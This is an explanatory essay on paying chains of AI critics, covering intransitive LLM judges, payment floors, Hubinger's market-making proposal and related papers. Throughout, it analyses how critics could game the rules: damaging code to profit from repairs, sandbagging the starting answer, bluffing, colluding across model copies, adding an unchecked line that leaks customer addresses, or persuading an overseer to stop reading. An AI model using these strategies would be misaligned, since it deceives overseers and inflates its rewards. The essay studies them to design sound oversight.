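| Readability | C | A | B |

The judge prefers whichever summary is better on two of the three criteria, so it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the chain starts at A, one critic can replace it with C, the next can replace C with B, and a third can replace B with A. Each critic earns $1, so the overseer has paid $3 to get back the summary she started with. Critics can repeat this cycle, and she pays another $3 each time.

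If a score *V* produced these payments, all three of these equations would have to hold:

***V*(C) − *V*(A) = 1, *V*(B) − *V*(C) = 1, *V*(A) − *V*(B) = 1**

The left-hand sides add up to 0 and the right-hand sides add up to 3, so no such score exists. Without one, the terms in the total payment don't cancel, and the total payment has no upper limit.

The judge in this example ranks the summaries consistently on each criterion, and the cycle comes from combining the criteria by majority. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models on a test using measures such as accuracy, speed and length of output, and found at least one such cycle in 51 of the test's 57 subjects. A subject counted if it had a single cycle among any three models and any three measures, so the result shows that cycles can easily arise, but not how often a judge would encounter one.

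*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two older models had inconsistent preferences among three answers. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent for about 4 percent of instructions when the models that wrote the answers differed clearly in ability, and for 8.5 percent when they were closely matched. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was always above 20 percent. The GPT-4-Turbo results are a problem for a chain of critics, because its successive versions are often nearly equal in quality. The order in which the judge saw the answers explained only part of the inconsistency. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) also found cycles that neither random variation nor the wording and order of the prompt could explain.

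Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Back to Blackwell* that splitting a judgement into separate criteria made cycles less common but didn't eliminate them.

Payments can fail to telescope even when the judge ranks the answers consistently. Suppose the overseer pays by strength of preference, measured as the logarithm of the odds that the judge favours the new version. The judge favours B over A with 70 percent probability and C over B with 70 percent. For the payments to telescope, it would have to favour C over A with about 84 percent. If it does so with only 75 percent, going from A to C through B earns 1.69, while going directly earns 1.10.

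One remedy is to compare every version with the starting answer and use the judge's preference as *V*. This restores telescoping, but the choice of starting answer can affect which revisions earn money. If the chain in the example starts at A, C gets the highest score and B the lowest, so a critic would lose money by replacing C with B even though the judge prefers B to C. Xu and colleagues found that rankings of language models also depended on the choice of baseline.

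They recommend comparing every answer with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that finds the scores that best fit the answers' wins and losses. In the example, A, B and C each win once and lose once, so they get equal scores and going around the loop earns no reward. But three hundred revisions and a starting answer make 45,150 pairs to compare. Xu and colleagues reduce the work by matching each new entry mainly with others of similar strength.

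An overseer can also test a judge before she relies on it. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend a measure from the statistics of paired comparisons:

**consistency = 1 − (number of three-way cycles ÷ largest possible number)**

A judge's consistency is 1 if its preferences contain no cycles, and 0 for the judge in the example. It can be calculated without knowing which answers are really better, but for the same reason, a high score doesn't show that the judge prefers better answers. A judge that always prefers the longer summary has a consistency of 1, and critics could earn money from it by adding words.

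## Can a critic profit by making the answer worse, holding back or splitting its work?

A critic gains nothing by breaking an answer and repairing it, or by submitting one revision in pieces, as long as it receives the full difference in score and pays when the score falls. Both can become profitable if the overseer waives the losses or rewards change instead of improvement. Holding back is harder to prevent, because a critic with more than one turn can sometimes earn more by hiding or misreporting what it knows, even under Hanson's original rule.

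### Breaking the answer and charging for the repair

Suppose the refund code passes 60 of the 100 hidden tests, and a critic knows how to raise that to 70. At a dollar per test, the critic earns $10 for making the honest revision. It could instead delete some working functions, so that only 30 tests pass, and restore them on its next turn along with the real fix. If payments follow the full difference in score, whether up or down, the critic owes $30 for the first step and earns $40 for the second, for the same net $10.

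Now suppose the engineer cannot collect debts and pays nothing when a revision lowers the score. Under this rule, called a payment floor, a critic owes nothing for making the answer worse. The last column of the table shows a third rule, which pays only for beating the best score so far.

| Revision | Full difference | With a floor | Above best so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 60 to 70 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
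| Damage: 60 to 30 | −$30 | $0 | $0 |
| Repair: 30 to 70 | $40 | $40 | $10 |
| Damage and repair together | $10 | $40 | $10 |

With a floor, the critic earns four times as much for the same final code. Each further time it takes the code from 70 to 30 and back, it earns another $40, so there is no limit to what the engineer could pay.

She could add up each critic's differences over the whole chain and apply the floor only to the total. A critic working alone would then earn $10 again. But if one critic makes the answer worse and a partner repairs it, the first critic's total is −$30, which the floor raises to zero, and the partner still collects $40.

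A deposit makes the trick unprofitable only if it covers all the damage. If the critic has deposited only $10, it loses $10 for the damage and earns $40 for the repair, a profit of $30. A critic can do up to $60 of damage to code that passes 60 tests, so every critic that works on it would have to deposit $60 for the chance to earn at most $40, and critics with little money would be shut out.

Training needs no deposits. But if the trainer rounds negative rewards up to zero, perhaps to keep critics from learning to leave every answer unchanged, a critic again loses nothing by making the answer worse.

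### Paying only for a new best score

The third rule in the table avoids negative payments altogether:

**payment = new score − highest earlier score, or 0 if the new score is no higher**

These payments add up to the highest score in the chain minus the starting score, so the total stays capped. The engineer should then use the highest-scoring version instead of the last one. Each critic should also start from that version. Otherwise, a critic that brought damaged code from 30 tests back up to 55 would earn nothing for useful work.

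This works well for tests that give the same result every time, but badly when the score is noisy. Suppose a summary deserves 70 points, but a grading model's marks for it are normally distributed around 70 with a standard deviation of 5. The critics change a few words at a time and never improve the summary. The highest of ten marks, including the one for the starting version, is on average 7.7 points above 70, and the highest of a hundred is 12.5 points above. The overseer pays for all of those points. With full differences, she would pay the last mark minus the first, which averages zero.

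### Why a floor rewards exaggeration

A floor also spoils the incentive to forecast honestly, even for a critic that acts only once. Suppose the current forecast puts the chance of a faultless month at 50 percent, and the critic believes it is 60 percent. The engineer uses the quadratic rule with *b* set to $50. The last two columns weight the payments by the critic's belief.

| Report | Payment if no fault | Payment if a fault | Average, full difference | Average, with a floor |
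|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −$75 | $25 | −$35.00 | $10.00 |
| 60% | $9 | −$11 | $1.00 | $5.40 |
| 80% | $21 | −$39 | −$3.00 | $12.60 |
| 100% | $25 | −$75 | −$15.00 | $15.00 |

With full differences, only the honest report in this table has a positive average. With a floor, the critic earns the most by claiming certainty, almost three times as much as it would by reporting honestly. Even a report of 0 percent, which contradicts its belief, earns more than the honest one. A critic that knows nothing, and so believes 50 percent, can expect $12.50 from reporting either 0 or 100 percent.

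Paying only for improvement on the best score so far doesn't help here, because the first critic would still receive the payments in the last column. This would cap the total payment, but critics would still exaggerate their forecasts. The overseer therefore needs deposits for forecasts, or the market form of the rule, in which a critic pays for its shares in advance.

### Splitting a revision into pieces

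A critic that has found two faults could fix one now and the other on its next turn. If nobody else acts in between, the two payments add up to what a single revision would have earned. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) uses this property of the logarithmic rule in several proofs. With tests, splitting can lose the critic money, since another critic might find the second fault first.

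This changes if the overseer pays for the size of each movement in either direction. Suppose the engineer pays a dollar for every percentage point by which a critic changes her opinion. One argument that moves her from 50 to 90 percent earns $40. A series of arguments that takes her from 50 to 90, back to 50 and up to 90 again earns $120, though it also leaves her at 90 percent.

A critic can do this without lying. In the comments on *AI safety via market making*, Rohin Shah describes a judge who has to estimate how many of a large number of coins came up heads, but can look at only one coin at a time. The judge counts each unseen coin as half a head, so every coin the critic reveals moves the estimate by half a head. If the critic revealed five heads and five tails in alternation, the estimate would move ten times and end where it started. Revealing all ten coins together wouldn't move it.

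A fixed fee for each change of mind would be worse still, because a critic could profit by dividing even a steady movement into tiny steps. According to the post, Paul Christiano concluded that Grace's proposal to pay an informant for changing the buyer's mind was untenable, because a liar could split its information into arbitrarily small pieces.

The remedy is to deduct exactly as much for reversing a change to the answer as the change earned. The overseer therefore needs a score that defines which direction is better.

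### Holding back a fix

Even with a proper score, a critic's pay can depend on when it submits its work. Suppose two critics have each worked out a different fix for the refund code. Either fix alone would make 2 more tests pass, but both together would make 20 more pass. The first critic to submit earns $2 and the second earns $18, so each would rather wait. Now suppose both critics have found the same fix, which makes 10 more tests pass. The first to submit it earns $10 and the other earns nothing, so both hurry.

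*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) defines pieces of information as substitutes if each is worth less once the others are known, and as complements if each is worth more. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together.

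Chen and Waggoner's main result concerns forecasters who take several turns under a market scoring rule and can work out one another's information from honest reports. If their information satisfies a strict version of the substitutes condition, then in every equilibrium the forecasters reveal it as early as possible. If it satisfies the matching condition for complements, they delay as long as possible. If the substitutes condition fails, there is some order of turns in which no equilibrium has everyone reporting promptly. Chen and Waggoner also sketch how to extend these results to Abernethy and Frongillo's contests, so the results are relevant to machine-learning hypotheses as well as forecasts.

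The overseer can't always choose a scoring rule that turns complements into substitutes. Chen and Waggoner looked for a way to do this and got largely negative results. The overseer can sometimes avoid the problem by giving related parts of the work to the same critic, which would then submit both fixes at once and earn $20.

### Bluffing

Besides waiting, a critic can move the forecast in the wrong direction, let the others build on the false report, and then earn money by correcting the resulting forecast. Chen and colleagues worked out when this is profitable under the logarithmic rule.

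In the favourable case, the critics have separate evidence about a fact that is already settled. Suppose two critics each run a test for a particular fault in the refund code. Each test is right 80 percent of the time, and an error in one makes an error in the other no more likely. Statisticians call such evidence conditionally independent. With *b* at $100 and an opening forecast of 50 percent, an honest critic earns $19.27 on average if it reports first and $12.65 if it reports second. Chen and colleagues prove that with such evidence, reporting honestly and at once is the only equilibrium for any finite number of critics and turns.

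In the unfavourable case, the critics know about separate causes that jointly determine the outcome. Suppose the month will pass without a fault only if the refunds module and the bank payments module are both sound. Each has an even chance of being sound, independently of the other. Critic 1 has checked the first module and critic 2 the second, and the opening forecast is 25 percent. An honest critic expects $21.58 for going first and $34.66 for going second. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) explains that if the first critic is honest, the second in effect sees both pieces of information.

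Suppose critic 1 has found its module faulty and will have another turn after critic 2. If the engineer allows forecasts between 1 and 99 percent, critic 1 can honestly lower the forecast to 1 percent and earn about $28. It could instead pretend its module is sound and raise the forecast to 50 percent, losing about $41. If critic 2 believes this and its own module is sound, it raises the forecast to 99 percent. Critic 1 then lowers it to 1 percent and earns $460. Critic 1 gets this chance half the time, so the bluff earns $189 on average after subtracting the $41 loss.

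Critic 2 shouldn't be so trusting, of course. Chen and colleagues calculated an equilibrium for a simplified version of this game, in which critic 1 may either report honestly at first or act as if its module were sound. With even chances, and with forecasts of 0 and 100 percent allowed, critic 1 bluffs in a third of the cases in which its module is faulty. Critic 2, if its own module is sound, responds to an optimistic report by going only to 75 percent. This is how critic 1's two options then compare when its module is faulty:

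| Critic 1's first move | Payment for it | Average payment for second move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 25% to 0% | $28.77 | $0 | $28.77 |
| Bluff: 25% to 50% | −$40.55 | $69.31 | $28.77 |

(Rounding makes the second total look a cent too high.) The options are equally good for critic 1, so it has no reason to change how often it bluffs. It still benefits from the possibility of bluffing, because when its module really is sound, critic 2's caution leaves critic 1 something to earn on its second turn. Averaged over all cases, critic 1 expects $28.77, compared with $21.58 if everyone were honest, and the difference comes out of critic 2's earnings. The engineer's expected bill is $56.23 either way.

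The bluff doesn't cost her money, and if the chain runs to its end, the last forecast is correct. But she may stop too early. After critic 2's turn, for example, the forecast might be 75 percent for code that critic 1 knows is faulty. If the chain has no fixed end, the delay can go on indefinitely. Chen and colleagues prove that no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite number of moves if the causes are independent, turns are unlimited, and each critic's information always makes some difference.

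### Ways to discourage bluffing

The simplest remedy is to give each critic only one turn, because a critic that cares only about payment is always honest in its last report. But the overseer then loses whatever a critic might have added after seeing the others' work.

Chen and colleagues propose paying less for later moves. Suppose the engineer halves all payments and debts from the second round on. In the game with two modules, correcting critic 2 is then worth half as much, and critic 1 bluffs in one case in fifteen instead of one in three, by the same calculation as before. Chen and colleagues show that when two critics take turns, discounting makes the forecast approach the best possible one at an exponential rate in any equilibrium. Discounted payments no longer telescope exactly, but their total can't exceed the largest improvement the chain reached at any point.

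Discounting also penalises critics that find a fault late without having held it back. If payments halve every round, a fault found in the tenth round earns 1/512 of what it would have earned in the first, so the engineer should discount only mildly.

The operator could also spend more to keep participants truthful. Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, identify three conditions under which participants are truthful, but consider them too restrictive for real life. They designed markets that don't need these conditions, though the operator's worst-case loss is larger. They show that this is the smallest worst-case loss that keeps participants truthful without the conditions.

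Some questions need no remedy. Ban studied forecasts of quantities, such as a company's earnings. If all the experts' information follows a joint normal distribution and everyone knows how accurate each expert's information is, the experts always report honestly under the logarithmic rule, in any order and with any number of turns. An estimate of how many refunds the program will issue next month might come close to meeting this condition, but a yes-or-no question about two modules does not.

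### Does the information come out in the end?

Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, asks whether bluffing and delay can hide information forever. In his model, a fixed group of traders takes turns over infinitely many rounds before a deadline. Traders may bluff, and their information may be related in any way. He proves that for a large class of questions, which he calls separable, the forecast in every equilibrium approaches what the traders would predict if they pooled all their information.

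Roughly, a question is separable if, whenever the group is still uncertain about the answer, at least one trader may have information that would move the forecast. The question about the two modules is separable because the answer is "yes" for exactly one of the four possible combinations, so bluffing can only delay the answer.

On other questions, the forecast can fail to improve even when every critic is honest. Suppose the refund code works only if two modules record amounts in the same unit. Each module uses dollars or cents with equal probability, independently of the other. Critic 1 knows the first module's unit, and critic 2 knows the second's. Together they know whether the code works, but each alone still puts the chance of a match at 50 percent. If the forecast starts at 50 percent, neither has a reason to change it, and neither learns anything from the other's inaction.

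If critic 1 wrote one sentence about its module, critic 2 could settle the question. But the rule pays nothing for a reason that doesn't change the forecast, so critic 2 would get the whole reward. A separate payment for evidence, such as the one Hossain and colleagues propose, could give critic 1 a reason to write the sentence.

An overseer usually can't tell in advance whether a question will get stuck on a wrong forecast. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) shows that only two narrow kinds of question are separable no matter who takes part or what they know. For every other kind, some combination of participants and starting beliefs leads to a wrong forecast that nobody corrects.

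They also find that as research becomes cheaper, traders eventually reach the right answer on nearly all questions. In one example, two traders both value a security at 4/7 when it is really worth nothing, and neither has a reason to change that estimate. If the first trader can buy another clue, even an unreliable one, its estimate may fall to 5/14, and the second trader can then work out the true value from that number. However, the second trader profits from a clue that the first one paid for, which weakens the first trader's reason to buy it. An overseer might therefore provide basic tools, such as a test environment, for free.

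### Copies of one model

An overseer may well fill a chain with copies of the same model. If the copies have seen the same material, they have little information to withhold from one another. Chen and colleagues note that when all traders have the same information, they race to use it first.

Copies of a critic may also act as a group, because someone instructs them to or because they reason alike. This is harmless if the group controls the whole chain and each member is paid the full difference between its answer's score and the previous answer's score. The payments then add up to the last score minus the first, so the group earns the most by producing the best final answer, just as a single critic with one turn would.

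But if other critics take turns in between, the group can bluff. One copy makes the false report, and another corrects the critic that accepted it. Limiting each critic to one turn doesn't prevent this, because each copy acts only once. The overseer would have to treat all copies of a model as one critic.

The payment rule also leaves a gap at the start of the chain, because it charges nobody for a bad starting answer. Suppose a model could write refund code that passes 60 tests but deliberately writes code that passes only 30. If copies of the model then act as critics and raise the score to 70, they earn $40 instead of $10. Using full differences doesn't stop this version of the damage-and-repair trick, because the damage happens before the first payment.

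The engineer can close this gap by also paying the author for the difference between the starting answer and a benchmark that no critic can influence, such as last year's code. If last year's code passes 50 tests, an author that delivers code passing 30 owes $20, and one that delivers code passing 60 earns $10. Delivering the worse code therefore leaves the author $30 worse off, which cancels what the copies would gain from the extra repairs. Alternatively, she can get the starting answer from a source unconnected to the critics.

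### Interests outside the chain

A critic may also care about how the overseer uses the answer, like the one that a contractor bribed to raise the forecast to 90 percent. Under any proper scoring rule, a false report is worthwhile for a critic on its last turn if:

**extra outside benefit from the false report > expected score of the honest report − expected score of the false one**

Smaller lies are much cheaper. Suppose the same critic still believes 50 percent and *b* is still $100, but the contractor instead pays it $1 for every percentage point it adds to the forecast.

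| Report | Expected loss in score | Outside benefit | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | $0.50 | $5 | $4.50 |
| 60% | $2.04 | $10 | $7.96 |
| 71% | $9.70 | $21 | $11.30 |
| 90% | $51.08 | $40 | −$11.08 |

For small changes, doubling the exaggeration roughly quadruples the loss in score but only doubles the benefit. So when the benefit rises steadily with the forecast, the critic always gains from some exaggeration. This critic does best by reporting about 71 percent. If the engineer raised *b* to $1,000, the best report would be about 52.5 percent, so a higher *b* reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it.

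Other critics can correct the lie if they get a turn. One that also put the probability at 50 percent would expect to earn $9.70 by moving the forecast back from 71 percent, the same amount the first critic expected to lose. The critic with the outside interest therefore benefits from going last. The engineer can make this difficult by not announcing when the chain will end, or by keeping it open until no critic revises the forecast. How well such corrections work in practice is uncertain. Chen and colleagues describe the evidence from ordinary betting markets as mixed, with some attempts at manipulation succeeding and some markets resisting it.

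With written answers, a critic may be able to make one worse without losing any score. If it adds a line to the refund code that sends customers' addresses to an advertiser, and no test checks for this, its expected loss is zero, so any outside benefit makes the change worthwhile. As with the false tax report, a later critic would earn nothing for removing the line.

### Critics that ignore later steps

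Many of these problems would disappear if critics were myopic, meaning that each maximised its payment for the current step and ignored later payments. A myopic critic wouldn't bluff, hold back a fix or break the code to profit from a later repair, because each of these lowers its current payment. *AI safety via market making* depends on this property.

Myopia doesn't solve every problem. With a floor, a myopic critic would still exaggerate its forecasts, since the gain comes in the same step. The two critics that each know one module's unit would also still leave the forecast at 50 percent.

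A trainer can encourage myopia by rewarding each revision only with its own payment and passing no credit back from later steps. In the discussion below the post, its author, Evan Hubinger, concedes that such training avoids creating an incentive to plan ahead but doesn't guarantee that the model won't. A model may have learned to plan from other tasks, such as long programming projects. A critic that plans ahead also behaves exactly like a myopic one whenever planning offers no advantage, so the payments alone don't distinguish them.

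Hubinger therefore suggests having another model inspect the critic for signs of planning. He expects this to be easier than checking that a model optimizes only for its current task, because the inspector would only have to detect whether the critic plans over several steps, not how far ahead it looks. When he wrote this in 2020, it was unknown whether such an inspection would work. An overseer who hires critics from an outside firm may not be able to inspect them, and the firm has good reason to consider its total earnings.

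Myopia would also prevent some useful work. A critic with two turns would normally be willing to lose 10 tests by reorganising the refund code to gain 30 later, but a myopic one would not.

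## What happens when the score is the overseer's own opinion?

An overseer who has no tests to run can still pay critics according to how they change her mind. She then rewards whatever persuades her, and the payment rule's guarantees apply only to her final opinion. Whether that opinion is true depends on how well she judges evidence and how hard it is for critics to defend a true claim.

An overseer sometimes has little choice but to use her own opinion as the score. Arbital's *Adversarial collaboration*, a post from Paul Christiano's blog on controlling AI, describes a hypothetical employer whose staff are much smarter than she is. She asks them to design an AI that will act on its own in the world. She can test their design in many environments, but an AI that secretly served the staff's interests would behave well while she was watching, so she can't use test results to decide which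 design to reward. She could instead reward designs that she understands and finds clearly good, but her staff would then use their ingenuity to convince her.

### Paying an informant for each change of mind

In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, Grace considers a buyer with a yes-or-no question and an informant she doesn't trust. The buyer can verify that each piece of evidence is real, but the informant chooses which pieces to show her, so it can probably make a case for either answer. Grace suggests paying the informant every time the buyer changes her mind within a set period.

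Suppose the period is about to end and the buyer's conclusion differs from the one she would reach if she saw all the informant's evidence. The informant can then earn one more payment by showing her the rest. An informant that wants money will therefore leave her with the conclusion that all its evidence supports, though she may not have seen all of that evidence.

The buyer could cheat by never admitting that the evidence had changed her mind. Grace proposes tying the buyer's stated belief to an action. For example, the engineer could announce that the refund code will go live on Friday if she records that day that she thinks it's safe. If she then kept a false record to save money, she would launch code she thought faulty, or hold back code she thought sound. When no action depends on the question, the buyer can commit to a bet instead. Grace also thinks the scheme works for questions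 about what someone ought to do, even if the informant neither shares nor understands the buyer's values.

As Christiano objected, a liar can earn more by splitting its information into tiny pieces. If the buyer's time is limited, this can also leave her with the wrong answer. Suppose the engineer weighs every fact equally and will launch the code only if she knows more facts for it than against it. A critic knows six facts for it and five against. If the critic alternates, starting with a fact for it, each fact reverses her decision, and the critic earns eleven fees instead of one.

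Now suppose she will read at most ten messages. She starts out against launching, so an even number of changes of mind leaves her against it and an odd number leaves her in favour. The critic can earn ten fees by alternating and never mentioning its last fact. Leaving her with the right answer earns it at most nine. Grace's argument assumes there is always time for one more message, which isn't true here.

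### A market in the overseer's final opinion

Hubinger's proposal in *AI safety via market making* also rewards changes of mind, but the mind in question belongs to a model that predicts what the overseer will think. For a yes-or-no question, a round of training goes like this:

1. The predictor reads the question and estimates the probability that the overseer will say yes at the end.
2. The critic writes an argument meant to move that estimate as far as possible, in either direction.
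3. The predictor reads the argument and gives a new estimate.
4. The two models repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing or they reach a set number of rounds.
5. The overseer reads all the arguments and gives her own final probability.

The trainer rewards the predictor for estimates close to the overseer's final view, and the critic for how far each argument moved the estimate. In the example round below, the question is whether the refund code will run for a month without a fault, and the engineer's final estimate is 60 percent.

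| Latest argument | Predictor's estimate | Critic's movement | Predictor's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | none | 10 points |
| An outside audit found no faults | 80% | 30 points | 20 points |
| The audit left out the tax report | 55% | 25 points | 5 points |
| The tax report rarely reads refunds | 60% | 5 points | 0 points |

With enough training, the predictor should anticipate these arguments and start at 60 percent. The trainer then discards the critic and deploys only the predictor, which should predict what the overseer would think after hearing all the relevant arguments. Hubinger doesn't expect the critic to be very useful by then, because the predictor constantly learns whatever the critic can contribute.

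The name comes from an analogy with a trader who can influence the event it bets on. Suppose a share pays $1 if the engineer ends up saying yes. The share costs 50 cents, and a trader has an argument that would raise the chance of a yes to 80 percent. The trader buys shares, presents the argument, and then holds shares worth 80 cents each. If its argument would lower the chance, it buys "no" shares instead. A stable price therefore suggests that no available argument would move it, and that it already reflects arguments nobody has made yet.

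For open-ended questions, the predictor, which can be a language model, assigns a probability to each text the overseer might write as her final answer. To discourage lies, Hubinger would attach to each argument a saved copy of the critic that wrote it. In later rounds, the critic could question that copy or examine its internal workings. If the outside audit in the table never took place, exposing the lie would change the estimate a lot and earn a large reward. Hubinger hopes the critic would learn that lies get caught, which assumes someone can detect them.

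It isn't clear that training would reach the stable state the proposal aims for. In the discussion below the post, Rohin Shah points out that the critic earns nothing once the predictor gives the right final estimate from the start. It could do better by choosing at random which arguments to make, since the predictor would then be unable to foresee what the overseer will hear. Hubinger replies that such a critic takes into account how its own habits affect the predictor, which he doesn't count as myopic. He would rule it out with the same step-by-step rewards and inspection that he proposes against planning ahead. (They also disagree about whether debate can settle harder questions with the same amount of reading, or whether letting critics cite the predictor's own answers would close the gap.)

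### When the opinion settles in the wrong place

The predictor's estimate can also stop changing for reasons unrelated to the truth. A commenter, Ofer, describes an argument that changes the overseer's mind and also persuades her to stop reading. Nothing the critic writes afterwards can affect her, so the estimate settles immediately. Another commenter gives a similar example, in which a message tells her to run out of the room.

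Even an overseer who reads everything may end up wrong. Hubinger accepts that some false arguments may convince people more than any true one, even after they have heard every counterargument. The critic may also fail to think of the argument that would expose a mistake, in which case the estimate will settle around the mistake as firmly as it would around the truth.

Wei Dai, another commenter, asks about questions that take a very long time to think through, such as whether liberal democracy is a good idea. An educated person might have wondered about this in 1690, and people are still confused about it after centuries of discussion. If training always stops after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor learns to forecast the overseer's view at that point. On a question like this, her view may depend mostly on her background and psychology.

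Hubinger intends to stop only when the estimates settle. But he says nobody can yet predict what the model would do with a question that takes longer to settle than any in its training. Wei Dai worries that an overseer may have to answer such a question quickly, for instance when deciding whether to support a system of government run by AI.

### What happened when researchers tried it

In 2024, Holmes built a toy version for a course on AI alignment (*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*). It showed that freely available language models could play both roles, but it left out the training steps and did not measure whether the method worked.

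*From Competition to Coordination* tested the procedure in 2025 on 16 models and five sets of questions with known answers. In one sample question, the model had to judge whether it was morally wrong for someone to clean the dishes with dishwashing liquid. The same model played both roles in each trial. As the "market maker", it made a claim, gave its reasons and stated a probability. As the "trader", it read this judgement and wrote one sentence meant to raise or lower the probability as far as possible, and it was told not to make up information. The exchange ended after ten judgements, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another.

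The researchers prompted the models without training them, and neither role received a reward. There was no separate overseer whose final view the market maker had to predict, so it just gave its own opinion. The experiments therefore tested whether a model answers better after exchanging arguments with a copy of itself, rather than the incentives that Hubinger proposed.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each family of models gained or lost, on average, between a model's first judgement and its last. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, Scruples uses dilemmas from online advice forums, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 tests everyday knowledge. The two ETHICS sets cover basic moral intuitions and fairness.

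| Models | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS Commonsense | ETHICS Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five GPT models | 2.74 | 1.19 | 0.99 | 1.77 | −0.31 |
| Seven Qwen3 models | 6.08 | 6.05 | 6.67 | 6.05 | 9.99 |
| Four Llama 3 models | 5.00 | 1.14 | 0.89 | 0.66 | −0.86 |

(The paper gives the GPT average on ETHICS Justice as −1.00, but its figures for the five models average −0.31.)

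The abstract reports gains of up to 10 percent, which matches the Qwen3 average on ETHICS Justice. The other two model families, GPT and Llama, got slightly worse on the same questions. Most of the Qwen3 gain came from three mid-sized models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which improved by 18 to 20 points. The largest, with 235 billion, improved by less than half a point. Some individual gains on other tests were also large, such as almost 17 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on TruthfulQA. But accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test, and 20 of those involved GPT or Llama models.

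The paper suggests that mid-sized models benefit most because they can follow the arguments but are still uncertain enough to change their answers. The Qwen3 results on ETHICS Justice fit this explanation, but other results don't. The 235-billion-parameter model gained the most in its family on Scruples, and the lightweight GPT-4.1 nano gained more than the other GPT models on every test.

The paper lists the gains but not the accuracies behind them, so a gain of 20 points could mean going from 50 to 70 percent or from 75 to 95. The only baseline is the first judgement, so the models might have improved as much by reconsidering their answers without a trader. The stopping rule is also loose, since it counts probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60 as settled even though the model changed its answer from "no" to "yes". The researchers assumed that both roles acted in good faith and did not test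 a trader that tried to deceive.

### Waiting until the end to judge each contribution

Hubinger's critic earns money for moving an opinion in any direction. The marginal-value mechanism of Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh pays for improving a decision, and it isn't limited to forecasts. The critics are copies of one model and all know the same things. In turn, each may give the overseer a piece of information, which has a price that reflects what it costs to provide. After each piece, she notes what she would do if she had to decide on that basis. The chain ends when a critic expects to gain nothing by adding more. She then goes back over the chain and rewards each contribution:

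**reward = value of her choice after the contribution − value of her choice before it − price**

At the end of the chain, the overseer uses everything she has learned to estimate the value of her choice before and after each critic's advice. The intermediate values cancel, so the rewards add up to the value of her last choice minus the value of her first, less all the prices. She therefore never pays more in total than she finally thinks the advice was worth.

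Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use a forecast to show why the engineer should wait. Suppose she has to state the chance that the refund code will fail next month, and starts at 10 percent. A critic knows that the code paid a customer twice during a trial. Learning only this would raise her estimate to 40 percent. The critic also knows that the trial used an older version of the payments module. If she knew both facts, her estimate would be 20 percent.

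The next table applies the logarithmic rule with *b* set to $100 and ignores prices. The engineer calculates each reward without waiting to see whether the code fails. She weights the two possible outcomes by her own belief, either just after hearing the information or once she knows both facts.

| Contribution | Judged at once | Judged after both facts |
|---|---|---|
| Double refund only: 10% to 40% | $31.12 | −$4.71 |
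| Context added later: 40% to 20% | $9.15 | $9.15 |
| Both facts together: 10% to 20% | $4.44 | $4.44 |

If the overseer pays immediately, a critic with only one turn earns seven times as much for telling the misleading half of the story as for telling all of it. A second critic could earn $9.15 by adding the context, so the overseer's forecast might still reach 20 percent. But she would have paid $40.27 in total for a change in her forecast that she values at $4.44. The payments no longer telescope, because she judged the two contributions by different beliefs.

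If she waits, the critic that mentions only the double refund owes $4.71 once another critic supplies the context. The first critic can foresee this because all the copies know both facts, so it does better to give her both at the start and earn $4.44.

### Information that nobody can profitably answer

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe what critics would do if all of them reasoned this way. They say a reply *extends* the information so far if the overseer, after hearing it, thinks it was worth its price. Information is *inextensible* if no reply extends it, or if every reply that does has a counter-reply that makes the whole collection inextensible. In other words, any critic that challenges it will be successfully challenged in turn.

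In the refund example, the double refund alone is not inextensible. The context extends it, provided the context costs less than $9.15, and no critic has an answer to it. The two facts together are inextensible if the critics know nothing else that matters.

The theorem concerns a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a set of strategies from which no critic would gain by departing at any point, including points the chain never reaches. In such an equilibrium:

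- The first critic's contribution is inextensible.
- Every later critic contributes nothing.
- Among all inextensible contributions, the first critic chooses the one that the overseer values most once she has heard it.

The later critics stay silent because they know nothing the first one doesn't. If another critic could profitably add something, the first could include it in its own message and collect that reward as well. So the overseer reads only one message, but the quality of that message depends on other critics being ready to challenge it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh stress that the number of critics must not have a fixed limit. A fixed group could collude to raise its total reward, but in an open chain another critic could always arrive and expose the collusion.

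### When the truth costs too much to defend

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also give an example in which the equilibrium leaves the overseer with the wrong decision. In terms of the refund code, suppose the engineer has to choose between keeping last year's code and launching the new version. Given everything the critics know, the new version is better, and the right choice is worth $1,000 more to her than the wrong one. Three facts bear on the choice:

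| Latest fact | Better choice, as far as she can tell | Cost of providing the fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | Old code | none |
| An audit found no faults in the new code | New code | almost nothing |
| The audit tool has missed faults in similar programs | Old code | almost nothing |
| A full check finds none of those faults here | New code | $100,000 |

She would do best if she heard only about the audit. But if one critic mentions it, another can earn about $1,000 by pointing out the tool's record, and the first critic then owes $1,000. A third critic could save the first from that loss by running the full check, but the check would cost it $100,000 and earn it $1,000. So no critic mentions the audit, and she keeps the old code.

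If the full check cost only $100, a critic would run it whenever someone criticised the audit, for a profit of $900. A critic thinking of pointing out the tool's record could foresee this and would expect to end up owing $1,000, so it would stay silent. The first critic would report the audit, and the engineer would launch the new code without anyone having to run the check.

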